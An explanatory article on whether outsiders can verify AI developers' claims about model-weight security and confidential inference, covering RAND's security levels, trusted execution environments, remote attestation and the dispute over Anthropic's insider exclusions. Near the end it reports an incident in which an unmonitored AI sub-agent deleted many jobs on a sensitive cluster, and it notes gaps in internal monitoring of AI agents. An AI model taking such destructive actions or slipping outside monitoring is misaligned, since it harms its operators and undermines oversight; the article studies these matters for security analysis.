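# Can outsiders verify AI developers' claims about weight security and confidential inference?

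## Weights, confidential inference and what it means to verify a claim

A large AI model is stored as a very big file of numbers, called weights. Companies that build such models promise that outsiders and disloyal staff will not get a copy of the file. Fewer companies promise that users' prompts go to machines whose operator cannot read them. Both promises concern events inside data centres that customers, journalists and most officials never enter. Whether an outsider can check them depends a good deal on exactly what the company has promised.

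### What a thief gets

The numbers in the file are the model's weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The research organisation RAND focused on them in its report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) because almost everything expensive about a model goes into them: the computing time, the data and the engineering. The report cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that inference, which means running the finished model to get answers, cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

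A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. To use the model, the thief needs only processors and the architecture, which is the arrangement of calculations that use the weights. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights because it is a small amount of information and many engineers have to know it. Someone who has the weights may also be able to work out the architecture from their structure.

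The developer also can't monitor how people use a stolen copy of the model. When customers reach the model over the internet, the developer can filter requests, keep logs and close accounts. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, observed that openly published weights make it harder to monitor use and misuse, and theft has the same effect. Nobody can recall a stolen copy. The defender's one physical advantage is the size of the weights, which run to terabytes for a leading model and make a copy in transit easier to notice.

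### Why the machine has to read everything

Engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), in transit (crossing a network) and in use (undergoing computation). Ordinary encryption protects data well at rest and in transit, but data in use is harder to protect. Inference multiplies numbers derived from the prompt by the weights, layer after layer, and a normal processor can multiply only numbers it can read. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the model developer Anthropic, therefore starts from the premise that the computation needs full access to inputs, outputs and weights.

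On an ordinary cloud server, the host can also read the weights and the user's text. The host is the software that the machine's owner controls, including the hypervisor, which runs several customers' virtual machines on one computer. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that a cloud provider with hypervisor access can read this data in plain form, whatever protection the application adds.

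Homomorphic encryption lets a computer calculate on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Forough and colleagues put the overhead of this and related cryptographic methods at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them too slow for interactive use of models with billions of weights. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) reports that one encrypted input of 103 tokens took 1.86 hours to pass through a 12-block model on a single data-centre graphics processor, even with the step that turns tokens into numeric vectors done before encryption. Homomorphic encryption hides the data, but by itself it does not show that the server performed the right operations.

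Commercial services have therefore turned to hardware to provide what the industry calls confidential inference, which means running a model so that the operator of the machines cannot read the prompts and answers, the weights, or both.

### Three parties and two aims

Different parties want different protections from confidential inference. Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three. The model owner trained the model and holds the weights. The data owner, usually the end user, supplies prompts and receives answers. The service provider supplies the machines, and is called a compute provider when it owns the data centre where another company's model runs. One company can fill two of these roles, as when a developer serves its model from its own data centre.

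The model owner wants to keep the weights secret from the other two parties, while the data owner wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the other two. These aims need separate engineering.

Suppose a hospital sends patient notes to a model in a commercial cloud. In one arrangement, the model owner encrypts the weights so that only a sealed part of the processor can decrypt them. But the hospital's connection ends at the provider's ordinary web server, which decrypts the notes before passing them along, so the provider can read them. In another arrangement, the hospital encrypts its notes so that only the sealed part of the processor can decrypt them, and uses a model whose weights anyone can download. Either service could be sold as "confidential AI", although the first protects only the weights from the provider and the second protects only the notes.

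The genomic experiment shows the same split between protecting the input and protecting the model, in a purely mathematical setting. Its encryption hid the numeric input from the server, but according to the study, the arrangement could not protect the model from a determined client.

### Enclaves, trusted parts and excluded attackers

The sealed part of the processor is called a trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave. Hardware isolates it from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), the standard industry reference, requires a TEE to provide some assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view or alter data in use inside it, or alter the code running there. These parties can include the host's operating system and hypervisor, the system administrators and the owner of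 the building.

Early TEEs protected a single program. Newer ones, such as Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine. For AI, the protection must also cover the separate accelerator chips that do most of the arithmetic, and the prompts and weights as they travel to and from those chips.

Users of a TEE must still trust its trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly and not be malicious for the security claim to hold. On a normal cloud server, this base includes the hardware, the host's software and the customer's own programs. The French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, in its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), describes the purpose of a TEE as reducing the base to the chip maker's processor, with its built-in firmware, and the software inside the enclave. ANSSI adds that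 cloud companies often include some of their own code in the enclave software, so users may still have to trust the company they hoped to exclude.

A threat model is the list of attackers and attacks that a system should withstand, together with those that it need not. ANSSI works with four attackers:

- another customer on the same machine
- a malicious administrator
- someone with physical access to the server
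- the chip manufacturer, or someone in its supply chain

Stopping the administrator is the selling point of the technology. According to ANSSI, hardware vendors explicitly leave out physical attacks and a compromised manufacturer.

The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, counts "basic" physical attacks, including monitoring of the wires between chips, as within scope and excludes only sophisticated ones, though it acknowledges grey areas that vendors treat differently. Readers therefore can't tell from the phrase "confidential computing" alone whether a product is meant to protect against a technician standing at the rack, and have to check that product's threat model.

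### RAND's five levels

RAND's 2024 report provides the common scale for security against weight theft. The scale ranks a system by the strongest attacker the system can probably stop. The attacker descriptions below come from that report, as reprinted in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND sequel that renames the weight levels WSL1 to WSL5.

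| Level | Attacker to withstand | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making an opportunistic effort | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with far fewer resources but real access |
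| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources such as intercepted communications |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion |

By definition, a system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart its level's attacker, whereas SL5, the highest level, requires only a plausible claim that it can. The 32 experts whom RAND interviewed largely agreed about what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

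In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was not currently possible, but its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for an SL5 facility that builders could construct today with proven technologies. The facility would only run trained models, and its security would require limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. The report recommends such sites for national security and emergency response. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with leading AI laboratories and government partners, sets out specific controls for SL5 as additions to NIST SP 800-53, a US government catalogue of security measures.

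RAND's scale overlaps with confidential inference at SL4, where it calls for confidential computing to protect weights in use. But a TEE is only one item on a long list that also covers guards, staff vetting and supply chains, and a single forgotten, less secure copy of the weights can make the other protections useless.

A security level describes how a system would probably fare against an attacker who may never have tried, so outsiders cannot determine it by observing the system. In *Security*, an undated talk about data centres and model weights, the speaker said that the laboratories' actual levels are "not publicly stated anywhere" and guessed that most had roughly finished SL2 and were moving towards SL3.

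### Who can check

Verifying a claim means testing it against evidence that does not rest on the claimant's word. Who can do this depends on the claim.

Some claims rest on public evidence, such as published source code, that anyone with enough skill can check. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, treats this as the ideal for every item on the list. Where outsiders can't check a claim this way, Z argues, the hardware has only moved the user's trust from one company to another.

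Verifying other claims requires an auditor whom the company lets in. Amazon's cloud division designed its Nitro servers so that its own operators have no access to customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that outsiders can find such restrictions difficult to verify, and point to a review of Nitro by the security firm NCC Group. The public can then read the auditor's report, but has to trust the auditor's competence and independence, and to notice which parts the auditor examined and when.

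A government can use legal powers or certification to check things that neither the public nor a hired firm can, but it may not have done so. ANSSI has certified several TEEs under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security evaluation. None was of the type that lets a remote user confirm what is running, and in October 2025 no Common Criteria profile existed for that function.

Only the developer can check the remaining claims. RAND accepts that some of these are legitimate, because companies cannot responsibly share some details of their defences. Even if such a claim is sincere, outsiders have only an interested party's word for it.

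### Three questions behind one promise

Suppose a chat company tells its users, "Not even we can read your prompts." This claim raises three questions, and in their marketing, companies tend to answer whichever is easiest.

The design is sound if the company would be unable to read prompts when the system works exactly as designed. The evidence is a design document, a stated threat model and the source code. A reviewer would look for the point at which the prompt becomes readable, and for any code that logs it or sends it elsewhere. The reviewer would also check whether "we" in the company's claim includes the compute provider's staff. In an example from Gloria Z, a user runs a personal assistant program in an enclave and confirms that the right program is running, but the program sends every prompt to an outside AI service. That service reads the prompts even though the enclave is working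 correctly.

Processors run a binary compiled from source code, so users need evidence that the binary matches the source the chat company described. If the company alone does the compiling, users cannot tell whether it added an extra function. The best evidence is a reproducible build, a process that lets anyone compile the published source and get an identical binary. Pattern Labs and Anthropic stress that every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the finished enclave. According to Gloria Z, few projects manage this, and a common substitute is a trusted outside build service that vouches for the result.

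**Is the published build what runs today?** The evidence for this is remote attestation, a signed statement from the server's hardware about which software was loaded. Without it, even a perfect build on the company's website doesn't show what is running on the server that answers the next prompt. The statement contains a measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software and its settings, which the user's app can compare with the published build. A transparency log, a public and append-only record of the versions the service may run, makes it harder to serve one targeted user a special version. This answer also goes out of date fastest, because when researchers find a flaw in the processor's firmware, a server that passed yesterday can fail today even though nothing on it has changed.

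Good evidence on one question often leaves the others open. An auditor who reviewed the code in March has assessed the design only as it stood then. An attestation whose measurement matches no published software shows that genuine hardware is correctly running an unknown program, which might be storing every prompt.

Specialists disagree about how much a user can learn on the third question. ANSSI holds that customers can never meaningfully attest a cloud provider's "confidential service", because the provider controls it and many customers share it. Gloria Z describes commercial designs in which the user's app checks an attestation before it sends anything. The difference seems to depend largely on whether the provider publishes its software. If it does not, ANSSI's verdict is hard to dispute, because the user has nothing to compare the attestation's measurement with.

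The same questions apply to a promise about weights, but different people receive the evidence. In confidential inference, the model owner normally checks the attestation that protects the weights, using a key server that releases the decryption key only to an enclave with the expected measurement. Users and the public take no part in that exchange. Confidential inference also protects the weights only while the model is answering prompts, whereas RAND's security levels extend to training, research and internal use, where employees handle the model every day. An app can refuse to talk to a server that fails its check, but it cannot find out how many copies of the weights exist or who has the keys to them.

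## What developers say about protecting weights, and which attackers they leave out

A developer's safety policy is usually the first place to look for claims about weight security, since it states which attackers the company intends to stop. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published its commitments in enough detail that outsiders argued about individual footnotes in late 2025. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft set their own terms, so Anthropic's promises and exclusions may not apply to them.

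### Who the ASL-3 standard should stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary, ties a model's safeguards to the harm the model could do. Until early 2026 it worked mainly through AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes two levels of security in detail. At ASL-2, the company's defences should probably stop most opportunistic attackers. At ASL-3, the company should be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

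Version 2.2 required ASL-3 security for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also required this security for models that could fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

"Most attackers" has a definition. Anthropic lists these groups as in scope:

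- hacktivists
- criminal hacker groups and organised cybercrime
- terrorist organisations
- corporate espionage teams
- internal employees, with a footnote that removes many of them
- state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques

Anthropic's claim about protecting its weights doesn't cover state programmes that specifically target the company, for example with a new chain of attacks or by recruiting an insider. It also doesn't cover roughly ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-days, which are software flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

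The same intelligence agency is therefore in scope if it happens upon one of Anthropic's servers while scanning the whole internet for badly maintained ones, but out of scope once it chooses Anthropic as a target. An agency that wants the weights of a leading model seems much more likely to carry out a targeted attack.

Anthropic justifies the exclusion by saying that further testing should confirm that the model would add little to the harm these attackers can already do, not by saying that they are unstoppable. That reasoning makes sense if the concern is weapons, since a state with its own weapons scientists gains less from a chatbot than an amateur does. It is weaker if the concern is theft itself, because a state that copies the weights still gets a leading model without paying to develop it.

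### What Anthropic says it has put in place

Anthropic first applied the standard in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic had not established that the model needed ASL-3 protection but could not rule it out. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the main measures among more than 100 new controls.

One protection is two-party control. An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the access then expires. Taking over one employee's account should therefore not be enough to steal the weights.

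Another measure limits egress bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the computing environments that hold the weights. Because the weights are large, a tight limit would make theft slow enough to notice and block. Anthropic called its 2025 version preliminary and more experimental than the other controls. It expected "over time" to reach limits low enough to make undetected theft very difficult, so in May 2025 they were evidently not yet that low.

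Anthropic also reported that staff laptops run only approved software and that engineers must cryptographically sign changes to sensitive code. It said 5.2% of employees worked on security or closely related jobs, within the 5–10% the policy had anticipated. Its list of remaining work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls had gaps when the standard took effect.

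This information is useful and more specific than a promise to take security seriously, but nearly all of it is Anthropic's own account. Under Version 2.2, outside auditors contributed, but the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, made the final decision on whether Anthropic had met the standard.

### The May 2025 change

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic implemented ASL-3. The only insiders that earlier versions explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised" ones. Version 2.2 excluded both state-compromised insiders and "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic (2026) describes this on its policy updates page as a minor revision to a footnote.

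The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the footnote defines it by access, not skill. A sophisticated insider has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and can't request it. An engineer who uses those systems every day and copies the weights on impulse therefore counts as sophisticated, so the standard leaves them out. It does cover a trained spy whom a rival company has planted in the accounts department, because the spy counts as basic.

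Anthropic's ASL-3 is not the same as SL3 on RAND's scale, despite the similar name. RAND's SL3 attackers include an employee with real access, and from May 2025 Anthropic no longer promised in its ASL-3 standard to stop such an employee.

Anthropic gave a separate reason for each kind of dangerous model. For models that could help with weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and thought a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that reliably defeats a model's restrictions) was more likely to cause this than theft. It added that the few employees who might be capable of theft did not change the risk much. For models that automate research, it worried mainly about the model itself sabotaging the company, which doesn't require stealing weights.

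These reasons explain why Anthropic might worry less about a rogue engineer, but they apply less well to an outside criminal who steals the engineer's login. A commenter on the later dispute objected that hacking an insider and using that person's access is a typical method, so if the exclusion covers much of the technical staff, it is hard to see how the company stays highly protected against organised crime. Two-party control is a partial answer, since one stolen account should not be enough. Its effectiveness depends partly on how many people can request access and approve each other's requests. Anthropic says in the policy only that the number of employees capable of theft is relatively small.

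### Habryka's complaint about compute providers

Anthropic doesn't run Claude only on machines that its own staff control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also serve Claude from their data centres. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued there in late 2025 that this arrangement probably put Anthropic in violation of its own policy. The argument went as follows:

1. Anthropic promises to withstand corporate espionage teams, and makes no exception for teams at Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
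2. These companies hold copies of the weights in many ordinary data centres. Habryka inferred this from the number of regions in which they offer Claude.
3. If a senior executive at one of them backed a theft, its team would have virtually unlimited physical access to the machines.
4. A competent team with such access could extract the weights without too much difficulty.

The fourth step is a technical claim, which Habryka supported partly with a design paper on confidential inference that Anthropic wrote with Pattern Labs. The paper describes what a data centre would need to protect weights from people with physical access, and Habryka wrote that most of those protections are not standard practice. ANSSI also observed that makers of secure processors exclude physical attacks from their security promises, so the step doesn't depend on anything unusual.

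Habryka did not claim that such a theft was likely. The post's discussion includes rough guesses of a 50% chance that at least one of the three companies has a team capable of this, and a 6% chance that any of them would consider an attempt on a competitor's weights worth the risk within the next year. Max Hodak, replying on Twitter, thought even this was far too high. He argued that a theft would be a felony, executives could go to prison, and the damage to Microsoft would exceed any gain. Habryka answered that executives sometimes commit serious crimes under pressure, citing Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests.

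Habryka questioned whether the policy meant anything, but did not think Anthropic was being especially reckless. If a company promises to stop a named class of attacker, Habryka argued, the promise should hold against members of that class who have a strong motive and an easy way in, and a rival AI developer that hosts the weights has both. In a postscript, Habryka added with much less confidence that Microsoft's data centres were generally thought less secure than the other two companies', so the new Microsoft partnership might also expose the weights to weaker attackers.

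### Anthropic's two replies

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company extends ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including cloud ones, and that it had made no exceptions for any of the partners Habryka named. He declined to discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka took this to mean that the data-centre companies could not extract the weights even with their executives' support. He agreed that this would settle the matter and asked by email whether his reading was right. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, addressed the concern. This reply suggests that Anthropic never promised to stop these people, although the public comment sounds like a claim that it can.

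Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, openly gave the second answer, that the May update had put the threat Habryka described out of scope. He said this was separate from Clinton's point about security at cloud partners. He also doubted that these companies have teams for stealing from their partners, or that their executives would approve a theft, at least until AI is far more capable.

Karnofsky cited a definition of insider threats from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He argued that people with authorised access form a natural category, whoever employs them, because they are hard to defend against for similar reasons and the company has its own motives for keeping the group small and well vetted.

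Habryka replied that none of the roughly five to fifteen people consulted about the policy had read it that way. They took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. Habryka guessed that the wider reading would cover 2,000 to 3,000 people, while readers of the policy had expected 50 to 100. Karnofsky thought there were fewer such people outside the company than inside, and did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

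The footnote is also ambiguous because it refers to access to *systems that process model weights*, which could include any technician who can reach the machine. Karnofsky had been thinking of authorised access to *the weights themselves*, and after asking around, he was still not sure why the footnote was worded that way.

### What "insider" has to mean

By this point there were three possible meanings of the word, and they have quite different consequences.

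| Who counts as an insider | Status of a data-centre technician at a partner company | What Anthropic has promised |
|---|---|---|
| People who work for Anthropic (Habryka's reading) | Outsider. A technician who steals for the employer belongs to a corporate espionage team, which is in scope | To stop the technician, even if the employer's executives help |
| Anyone who can get access to systems that process weights, whoever employs them (a broad reading of the footnote) | Sophisticated insider, out of scope | Nothing about this technician |
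| Anyone with authorised access to the weights (Karnofsky's reading) | In scope, unless the technician has authorised access | To stop people who can touch the machine but have no permission to use the weights |

Habryka's strongest evidence is the policy's wording. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the words "internal employees", which would be an odd place to define a group that includes Amazon's staff. The policy also separately requires Anthropic to document how its models meet the same criteria on a third party's machines. If the policy excludes everyone who controls those machines as an insider, that requirement loses much of its purpose.

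Anthropic's strongest argument is that the standard is meant to address the danger from individuals and small groups of terrorists, which was Karnofsky's main concern at this level of capability. A theft by Google would be a scandal, but Google is unlikely to build a biological weapon with Claude, and it already has strong models of its own. Defending against its executives would be expensive and do little to reduce that danger.

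Both points can be right, because one is about what Anthropic promised and the other is about what it would have been sensible to promise. Habryka seems to have the better case on the wording. A company may reasonably decide not to defend against its own hosts, but a reader could not have learned of such a decision from a list that includes corporate espionage teams and doesn't mention hosts.

It is much harder to tell whether Anthropic broke the policy. Karnofsky reads the policy as still requiring Anthropic to stop technicians and managers who lack authorisation. Karnofsky had the impression that Anthropic met this requirement, but noted that the decision was not Karnofsky's and that others knew more about how Anthropic had vetted its partners' controls. Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic met the requirement. Their disagreement was therefore a factual one, about whether people with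 physical access to the machines but no authorisation can get the weights out.

Another participant answered no, at least for competent cloud companies, and pointed to Amazon's Nitro servers, where NCC Group's review found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claim to shut out its own staff. The participant's point was that someone who can walk into a server room doesn't necessarily have access to the data on the servers. Habryka replied that people with unlimited access to hardware have a long history of successful attacks. Both can be right, because restrictions on what an administrator can do through the software don't determine what a laboratory team could do to the hardware. An outsider can't settle the question for Claude without knowing which machines store the weights and how their owners protect them, and Clinton had said he could not discuss partnerships.

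### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Karnofsky said during the exchange that he would push for the next version of the policy to be clearer on this point. He also said that including so much specific detail was probably a mistake. The next version mostly moved toward less detail. Anthropic rewrote the whole policy as version 3.0 in February 2026 and had revised it four times by July.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company says it cannot commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer stopped to build better defences while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the world might be no safer.

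This moved the most demanding weight security requirement from one column to the other. The table compares the closest matching categories in the two versions, because Anthropic also redefined the thresholds.

| What the model could do | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known kinds of weapon | ASL-3 security required. If Anthropic can't provide it or an equivalent interim measure, it deletes the weights | Anthropic will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections |
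| Help expert teams with advanced weapons | Anthropic expects to require ASL-4 security, details to follow | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more uses. The industry as a whole should have security roughly in line with RAND's SL4 |
| Dramatically speed up AI research | At least ASL-4 security, which would protect against theft by states | Ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development and other projects. The industry as a whole should have security roughly in line with SL4 |

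In 2025, Anthropic said it would have security that could withstand attacks by states before training or releasing a model that greatly accelerated AI research. In 2026, it recommended roughly that level to everyone and promised to work towards it. It still commits to delaying in some situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then hold back until it could make a strong argument that it had contained the risk.

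The recommendations are stricter about insiders than ASL-3 was. For models that automate research, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to show that even malicious employees with the greatest possible access, including the chief executive, could not do much to bring about a catastrophe. But this is also a recommendation that Anthropic does not promise to meet unilaterally. The new policy also does not define "insider" or specify whether a compute provider's staff count as insiders, so it does not settle the point on which Habryka and Karnofsky disagreed.

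Anthropic added a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports to make up for the loss of fixed requirements. The roadmap is a public list of goals with dates. Anthropic writes a Risk Report every three to six months, describing the safeguards in place and the dangers that remain.

Anthropic calls the roadmap's goals public targets, not hard commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that under the new policy the company promises to make a good argument and then decides for itself what a good argument is. This description is fair, though the old policy also left the final judgement to the chief executive and one other employee. Outsiders lose more from no longer having a fixed list of attackers, which gave people like Habryka something definite to check the company against.

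### What the roadmap and the risk reports reveal

The roadmap does at least show what Anthropic has been working on and where it has changed its mind. In February 2026, the company promised to start "moonshot" security projects. One of several candidates, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), was a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's life, from research onwards. That study would bear directly on the compute-provider problem, but it did not appear among the projects under way in April.

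Anthropic did go ahead with a small imitation of a research environment under extreme security, with isolated networks and matching physical protection. It moved the deadline for the first phase from May to September so that staff could work on more immediate improvements, and said it had become sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. In October it reported that it had built a prototype and broadly achieved the aim, but had not focused on the physical security controls.

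The other project was a method for checking that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights, which would help detect tampering. Anthropic reported a working prototype that had already caught one harmless fault. The method does not protect against a thief who copies the weights without changing them.

In the October edition of the roadmap, Anthropic (2026) added goals for platform security and the physical security of data centres, because it was building more of its own data centres and running more of its own machines. It aims to complete most of its listed security improvements by July 2027. Anthropic hopes and expects that its existing protections will keep it highly protected against most attackers, but says it cannot assure any specific level of effectiveness against future attackers.

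rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security specialist's reading of Anthropic's 186-page report, reports that the ASL-3 weight security protections still cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. They still exclude sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-day attacks. Anthropic adds that no developer of leading models, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers.

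This unusually plain admission is more informative than most of the controls listed around it. Anthropic also expects the problem to get harder because new computing capacity is coming online at providers with uneven security, models are improving faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive as the company closes off other ways of getting at a model's abilities. The remark about uneven providers resembles Habryka's postscript, although Anthropic doesn't name any company.

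In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi, 2026) thought that the August report contained a lot of new information that Anthropic had not been obliged to disclose, some of it rather alarming. He took this as a moderately good sign, provided that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst, which readers of the public version cannot check.

### Assumptions behind the claim

Even within its stated scope, a claim that weights are safe depends on several people behaving honestly and several systems working. Anthropic has disclosed some of these conditions, but readers can only infer the others from what its lists leave out.

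| Assumption | Has Anthropic stated it? |
|---|---|
| The compute provider is honest | Not clearly. Anthropic requires partners to have equivalent controls, and it counts attacks *on* cloud providers as a threat. The policy does not name the provider itself as a possible thief |
| The chip maker is honest | No. Anthropic plans for compromised suppliers in general, but its lists of attackers do not mention chip makers |
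| Senior staff and engineers with access are honest | Yes, since May 2025, by excluding sophisticated insiders |
| Physical security is sound | In part. The 2025 description of physical attacks is about offices. Goals for data centres arrived in October 2026 |
| Somebody would notice a theft | In part. Anthropic describes monitoring and limits on outgoing data, and admitted in 2025 that the limits were preliminary |

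The assumption about the compute provider matters most for Claude, because the provider controls the building, the machines and often the records of who touched them. Anthropic requires partners to have their own insider-threat protections, audit logs and approval procedures. These work well against a dishonest technician but are much weaker against a dishonest company, because the company would be running them against itself. Habryka doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras in these data centres, or access logs that the provider could not alter.

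Developers also have to trust the maker of the processors they buy. Encrypting the weights doesn't remove that need, because the processor has to read them to do any work. Trusting a large chip maker may be reasonable, but a reader of "highly protected" would not know that the claim depends on it.

Anthropic can say that it knows of no theft of its weights, but this is evidence of security only to the extent that it would have noticed one. Theft can be hard to notice because copying a file leaves the original in place. rud.is recounts an incident from the August report in which an employee whose AI use was not being logged set an agent to work on a cluster with very sensitive resources. A sub-agent outside the monitoring deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff found out because the jobs were gone. If the sub-agent had only read data, there would have been no damage to alert them.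 The incident shows that monitoring on sensitive machines had gaps, and rud.is reports that it still did not cover all employees or all usage. It doesn't show that a theft of weights would go unseen, because it was not an attempt to steal them and the system that monitors AI agents is separate from the limits on outgoing data.

### Would publishing more help attackers?

Developers' standard reason for not saying more is that details of a defence help attackers. Anthropic gives this as one reason for the redactions in its roadmap, along with protecting its intellectual property. Habryka also accepted the general point and did not press Clinton for technical details. The argument is sound for some kinds of information but weak for others.

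The case for withholding details is strongest for known weaknesses that nobody has fixed. The August report acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the company's internal monitoring of AI use, but describes them only in the unredacted version. According to rud.is, Anthropic wanted to keep the descriptions out of search engines and future models' training data. Publishing them would have given human or AI attackers instructions, and would have told the public little beyond the weaknesses' existence, which the report already discloses.

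The argument is weakest when applied to definitions. An attacker who works at a partner's data centre learns nothing useful from a sentence stating whether such people are in scope, but that sentence would matter a great deal to everyone else. Most of the dispute between Habryka and Karnofsky was about information of this kind, and Anthropic could have settled that part by defining one word.

It is also hard to justify keeping general descriptions of controls secret, because Anthropic has been publishing them for years. According to Anthropic, its planned measures in October 2024 included honeypots with fake model weights, which alert defenders when an intruder touches them. Disclosing this tells thieves that some of the weights they find may be fake, so the company presumably believes that a good defence can survive a fair amount of publicity. Cryptographers have long designed ciphers to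 stay secure even when the enemy knows everything except the key. Company security can't fully meet that ideal, since it depends on people and procedures as well as mathematics, but a strong defence should still work when outsiders know its outline.

The August report lists ten controls on weight theft, including limits on outgoing data, two-party approval, and hourly re-authentication for the most powerful cloud accounts. rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six. Naming them would help attackers choose which controls to target, but without the names, readers have to treat all ten as possibly weaker than they look. Comparing the security of compute providers poses the same problem, because it would help both customers and thieves identify the weakest one.

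A company can have independent reviewers read the information it withholds and tell the public whether it matters. Anthropic's policy includes such a procedure. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company would read a nearly unredacted Risk Report, then state publicly whether they agree with the redactions and whether any redacted passage affects their disagreements with the report. The review is required only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for it, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are so heavy that an outside reader could not judge the conclusions. Anthropic itself determines whether a model has crossed that threshold.

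## How remote attestation works and what it proves

Nearly everything outsiders know about how Anthropic protects its weights comes from Anthropic. Remote attestation can provide evidence that depends less on the company running the service. A user might check this evidence before sending a private prompt, or a developer might check it before sending encrypted weights to another company's data centre.

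### From power-on to a signed report

A server starts in stages. Firmware prepares the memory, a bootloader finds the core of the operating system (the kernel), and the kernel eventually starts the program that runs the model. In a measured boot, the machine hashes each component and adds the result to a protected register. If $M$ is the value in the register and $H$ is the hash function, each addition works like this:

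$M_{new} = H(M_{old} \| H(component))$

Changing, removing or reordering a component therefore changes the final value, which is the measurement.

*ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026), which presents a design for confidential AI on Intel and NVIDIA chips, describes how Intel TDX signs this value. The confidential virtual machine requests a report from the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machine from the host. The virtual machine then passes the report to the Quoting Enclave, a small program that runs in its own enclave. The Quoting Enclave signs the report with an attestation key, a secret key backed by Intel's certificates. The signed report is called a quote.

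The client, meaning the user's app or the developer's key server, then makes four checks:

1. The signature is valid, and the certificates behind it lead back to the chip maker, which has not revoked them.
2. The report contains a random number that the client has just sent, so it can't be an old report.
3. The processor's firmware is recent enough.
4. The measurement matches the expected value.

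The client should release a secret only after the machine has been checked. Gloria Z stresses this order because a service that loads weights or accepts prompts first leaves them temporarily on an unchecked machine.

The report also contains a public key that the enclave generated, and the client encrypts the secret with that key. If the key were not in the report, a dishonest host could show the client a genuine report from one machine and collect the secret on another.

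### Sending weights to an approved machine

The key server that protects a developer's weights runs the same check. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the server encrypts the weights' decryption key so that only the attested enclave can read it. The enclave then decrypts the weights in its protected memory. The host can copy the encrypted file but can't decrypt it without the key.

This makes the key server as important as the enclave. The most convenient option is a key service run by the cloud company that also hosts the model, but that company has physical and network access to the service and could bypass its rules. An intruder who takes over the developer's cloud account could also edit the rules. The developer can instead run its own key server, which it then has to secure, or keep the keys inside the TEE. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring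 developers to keep the keys inside the TEE.

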